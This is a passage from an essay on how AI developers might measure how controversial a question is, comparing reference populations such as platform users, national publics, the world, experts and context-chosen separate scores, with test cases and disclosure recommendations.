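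Dearden and Hand prefer the *epistemic criterion*, which says that teachers should treat an issue as controversial when "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason". Hand argues that education should develop rational thought, and that a teacher who stays neutral on a question the evidence has settled implies that consensus rather than evidence justifies belief. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, finds a second argument in Hand's work, that a teacher would have to use non-rational means to convince students of something the evidence leaves open, which is indoctrination.

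Tillson rejects both arguments. He agrees with Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014), who object in *The Controversy Over Controversies* that students who get no answer may simply assume the teacher wants them to work it out. He also points out that an argument can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable, so a teacher could persuade students honestly on an open question.

The objection about students is weaker for AI assistants. Someone who asks an assistant whether vaccines cause autism isn't doing a class exercise and has little reason to take a neutral answer as an invitation to research the question. Hand's argument against neutrality may therefore apply better to assistants than to classrooms.

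Tillson keeps the epistemic criterion for claims where being wrong is harmful, such as the claim that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. He thinks withholding a known answer in such cases is a moral failure as well as bad teaching. In *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, Bezalel uses case studies of conspiracy theories to reach a similar position, that the behavioural criterion fails and the epistemic one is necessary but not sufficient. Hand still defends his criterion in *Revisited* (2026), which returns to the 2008 article and surveys the objections to it.

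### Who judges what is reasonable

The epistemic criterion still requires choosing a population, but the choice is about whose judgment of reasonableness to accept rather than whose stances to count. Dearden used "reason" to mean the public knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking claims that people have developed by a given time. Somebody has to apply these to each item, and Horton observes in *Reasonable disagreement* that people often think their opponents' views are unreasonable but are less likely to think so of their own. If a developer's staff sort questions into reasonable and unreasonable disputes, the staff become the reference population, even if nobody records that.

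Dori-Hacohen gives the example of a study of health search results that treated the Western view of medicine as the only correct one, although users in China might disagree. A panel of Western doctors and a panel of practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine could both apply the epistemic criterion carefully and still list different questions as open.

Anders and Shudak count an issue as suitably controversial if and only if it is prevalent in students' social lives and experts actually dispute it. But they accept that people always identify authorities from some perspective, so a developer using this criterion would still have to decide which experts to ask. They also note that Trevor Cooling, in *What is a controversial issue?*, found Hand's criterion lacking in fairness and diversity, particularly towards religious beliefs.

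Another proposal, from public-reason liberals, is that schools should teach as true only what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Citizens would then be the judges, but somebody would first have to decide which citizens are reasonable. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that the proposal either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when its supporters try to avoid them.

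### The system's users

A platform's own users are the obvious reference population if it wants to predict arguments. Its moderators have to deal with disputes among those users, whatever the rest of the country thinks, and the users' votes and replies provide the data.

Users are a worse guide to which questions an assistant should treat as open. Dori-Hacohen considers someone who types "how does MMR cause autism?" into a search engine. This person assumes that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which studies have shown is false. If most of a system's users assumed the same, a score based on their views would mark the question as settled in favor of the false claim.

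A user population also changes when people leave. Suppose 700 users support a policy and 300 oppose it, so contention is 0.84. If 200 of the opponents leave because they are tired of losing arguments, contention falls to 0.44, although nobody has changed their mind. If the system then showed the minority view less often, it might drive away the remaining opponents too.

A developer can reduce this problem by tracking who leaves and weighting the remaining users to match the original mix. That would help a platform notice a shrinking minority, but it wouldn't make users' beliefs about vaccines more accurate.

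### The public of the user's country

People vote and live under laws in a particular country, so a Danish voter who asks about gun laws usually needs to know about the Danish debate. Diana Hess, who studies how teachers handle political issues, distinguishes open questions from settled ones and recognizes that the same question can be open in one place and settled in another. According to Tillson, Hess and Paula McAvoy propose a "politically authentic" criterion for some political questions, under which a question is open if it is live in a society's actual politics.

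Even a country can be too large a reference population. Anders and Shudak suggest that the debate over gun control might differ between rural American states, where up to half of households own guns, and cities with a lot of gun violence.

A more serious difficulty is that a national majority can be wrong. Hand made this objection to the *political criterion*, under which a moral question is open only if the public values of a liberal democratic state don't imply an answer. He called the idea of promoting whatever moral view a society currently favours "scarcely philosophically respectable". Anders and Shudak use divorce as an example. It was once contrary to public values, then became disputed, and was later accepted, so the label would have gone from settled to open and back to settled, with the opposite answer. A score based on the citizens of a slaveholding country could have marked slavery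 as settled in favour of the slaveholders, especially if enslaved people didn't count as citizens.

Defenders of a national score can reply that it should determine which views an assistant explains, not which it endorses. This reply works only if, when the score is low, the assistant reports the majority's view as a fact about opinion ("nine in ten people here oppose this") and doesn't present it as correct. A national score therefore suits questions about policy and political debate, as long as the developer doesn't use it to settle questions of fact or basic rights.

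### Everyone in the world

National scores leave out people in other countries who are affected by a decision. A country's public might agree that its factories should be allowed to pollute a river, while people downstream in the next country object. For climate policy, pandemics and wars, a worldwide score at least includes everyone affected.

The choice of weights makes a large difference. If every person counts equally, India and China supply over a third of the total weight, and Denmark less than a tenth of one percent. If every country counts equally, one Icelander has more than 3,000 times the weight of one Indian. Weighting people equally is fair to individuals, but it can hide what divides a small country. Those divisions are easier to see when countries are weighted equally, but only because each person in a small country then has far more influence than people elsewhere.

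Both versions can produce a score that does not describe any actual public, as pooling did with Sunday closing. A developer could avoid much of this by using worldwide scores only for questions whose consequences cross borders, and by weighting people according to how much a decision affects them. This raises the earlier difficulty with importance again, because someone must decide who is affected, and people who dispute a policy often also dispute whom it affects.

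### People with relevant expertise

On many factual questions, the view of a small group who know the subject is better evidence than the view of a large majority of laypeople. Tillson observes that the general public has not converged on the best-supported views of evolution, global warming, and vaccines and autism, because most people can't assess the evidence themselves. He compares expert agreement to several people working out a difficult sum separately and getting the same result, which gives us more reason to trust it.

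Experts have been wrong, though, and contention among them is the same whether the dissenters are right or wrong. Anders and Shudak mention plate tectonics, which geologists accepted only gradually. If one geologist in 50 had supported it at some early stage and the rest had rejected it, contention among geologists would have been 4 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.08, the same as the upper limit for evolution among American scientists today.

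Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* defends trust in a solid international scientific consensus. It points to molecular structures, such as the hexagonal ring of benzene, that scientists agreed on before microscopes confirmed them. Such cases can't prove that every consensus is right, but a developer only needs a source more reliable than the available alternatives.

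Expertise helps less when the dispute isn't about evidence. Dearden distinguished four kinds of controversy, which Anders and Shudak list in order of increasing difficulty:

- There isn't enough evidence to settle the matter.
- People agree on which considerations are relevant but weigh them differently.
- People disagree about which considerations are relevant at all.
- People start from different worldviews.

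Experts can often say whether the evidence is sufficient. But an embryologist who can describe how a fetus develops has no special authority on how to weigh its interests against the pregnant woman's. Anders and Shudak also cite the abolition of slavery as a case where a small group challenged what society took for granted. An expert criterion is hard to apply to that case, because it is unclear who would have counted as an expert on slavery's wrongness, and many of the people who understood it best had been enslaved themselves.

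### Separate scores, chosen by context

A developer can also keep several scores and use each where it fits. A moderation filter could use disagreement among the platform's users. An assistant could use expert opinion for questions of fact and the national public for questions of policy, and add the views of other affected countries when a policy has effects abroad. Keeping several scores preserves more information than keeping one, and the developer can later change which score it uses without collecting the data again.

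But it doesn't answer Dori-Hacohen's question, "Who, then, can decide when a topic is controversial?" Whoever writes the rule for choosing between scores has the same power as someone who picks one population for everything, and their use of it may be harder to see. The developer could also choose whichever score permits the most convenient behaviour in each market.

Publishing the rule in advance would make this harder. Outsiders could then look for items that one population's score would mark as open and another's as settled, since the choice of population would change the system's behavior only on those items. If the rule is public, separate scores are the best of the five options for a general assistant. For a filter that serves a single forum, a score based on that forum's users is enough.

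### Three test cases

The table lists the mistake each answer is most likely to cause in three difficult cases.

| Population behind the score | Evolution | Two nearly unanimous, opposed countries | A country that punishes dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's users | False balance, if they resemble the US public | Either mistake, depending on where they live | False consensus, because dissenters don't post |
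| The public of the user's country | False balance in the United States | False consensus in both countries | False consensus |
| Everyone in the world | False balance, wherever many people reject evolution | False balance, if each country can decide for itself | False consensus, if hidden dissent lowers the total |
| Relevant experts | Little risk of either | False consensus, if they mostly come from one side | False consensus, if they fear punishment too |
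| Separate scores | False balance, if the rule selects the public | False consensus, if users see only their own country's score | False consensus, if the score carries no warning |

US adults are far more divided over evolution than scientists are. According to notes on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher Emily Robertson distinguishes such disagreements between experts and the public from disagreements only among experts. An assistant should use the scientists' score when answering "Have humans evolved?" and the public's score when answering "What do Americans think about evolution?" A platform deciding whether a video about fossils will start an argument needs its users' score, even if the video's critics are mistaken.

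The public's score can also help an assistant decide what to correct. Tillson thinks teachers should mostly ignore views that the relevant experts reject, because raising them can create doubt. But he thinks teachers should address such views if students hold them or might adopt them. High public contention over a scientific fact is therefore a reason to mention the mistaken view and explain what is wrong with it, but not to give it equal standing.

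Warnick and Spencer Smith recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which teachers endorse the position they find most reasonable, give their reasons and encourage students to consider why that position might be wrong. This would work for evolution, but Tillson warns against using the same tone for everything. We are much more certain that dinosaurs existed than that an asteroid killed them, and students should be able to tell the difference. An assistant that added the same sentence about other views to its answers on both claims would hide that difference.

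Disagreements only among experts carry the opposite risk, false consensus. If physicists are split over a theory that most people have never heard of, contention is high among physicists and close to zero among the public. An assistant that used the public's score would probably present one side's view as established.

When people within each of two countries mostly agree with one another but the two publics disagree, each country's own score is low, as with Sunday closing. Dori-Hacohen suggests that a user in Israel and a user in Iran may hold very different things to be true, so that what one regards as fact is controversial or false to the other. An assistant that follows each country's own score gives both users the impression that nobody serious disagrees.

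When people agree within each of two countries but the countries disagree with each other, the right reference population depends on whether the countries have to share an answer. Each country can have its own rule on Sunday shopping, so treating the question as open in either one would be a false balance. Two countries that claim the same island can't settle the question separately, so each national score gives a false consensus, and the assistant should describe both claims wherever the user lives. Surveying historians or lawyers instead may not help if they also divide by nationality, because the score would then depend on how many came from each country.

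Fear of punishment can keep a survey-based controversy score low because people hide their disagreement, as may happen with homosexuality in Nigeria. Comments on local websites would probably be no more informative, and academics who could lose their jobs may not speak freely either.

Pollsters can get around some of this fear with a *list experiment*. They give half the sample a list of harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which ones. The other half gets the same list with the sensitive statement added. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the added statement, although no one has said whether they agree with it. The method needs a much larger sample than a direct question, and some people may still be too frightened to answer honestly.

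Without such evidence, an assistant should report that surveys show near agreement and that the law punishes people who say otherwise, but it shouldn't call the matter settled. Developers could also overcorrect by distrusting every low score from a repressive country. People there sincerely agree on many things, including that murder is wrong, so this would produce false balance. The assistant should give the warning only on questions that are dangerous for people to answer honestly.

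### What to publish with a score

Two existing documents support reporting much of the information that should accompany a published score. The American Association for Public Opinion Research has disclosure standards for polls. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman (2018), recommends what researchers should report about language datasets. Neither was written for controversy scores, so the table separates items already in these documents from inferences based on how the scores behave.

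| What to state | Basis |
|---|---|
| Reference population | Polling standards |
| Sampling frame and method of recruitment | Polling standards |
| Dates of data collection | Polling standards |
| Language of the questions or items | Both documents |
| Number of people | Polling standards |
| Weights | Polling standards, for survey weights; inference, for weights between countries |
| Treatment of people without a stance | Inference: including or excluding them can reverse a trend |
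| Separate scores by population, with the majority's position in each | Inference: pooling can hide opposed majorities, and so can two equal scores |

For scores based on raters, Bender and Friedman also recommend describing the raters. A developer should add which public the raters had in mind, though this too is an inference and not part of their recommendation.

Separate scores require enough people in each group. A poll of 1,000 adults has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but the margin for a subgroup of 100 is about ten. If a group is too small, the developer should omit its score and say so, because a missing score is less misleading than a precise-looking one based on a few dozen people.

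A complete entry can be short. An invented one for the question "Should gun laws be stricter?" might read: "Contention 0.33. Danish adults, drawn at random from the population register, March 2026, asked in Danish. 1,000 people, weighted by age and region. No 82%, yes 10%, no stance 8% (included)." Readers who prefer to exclude people with no stance can use those shares to calculate a contention of 0.39.
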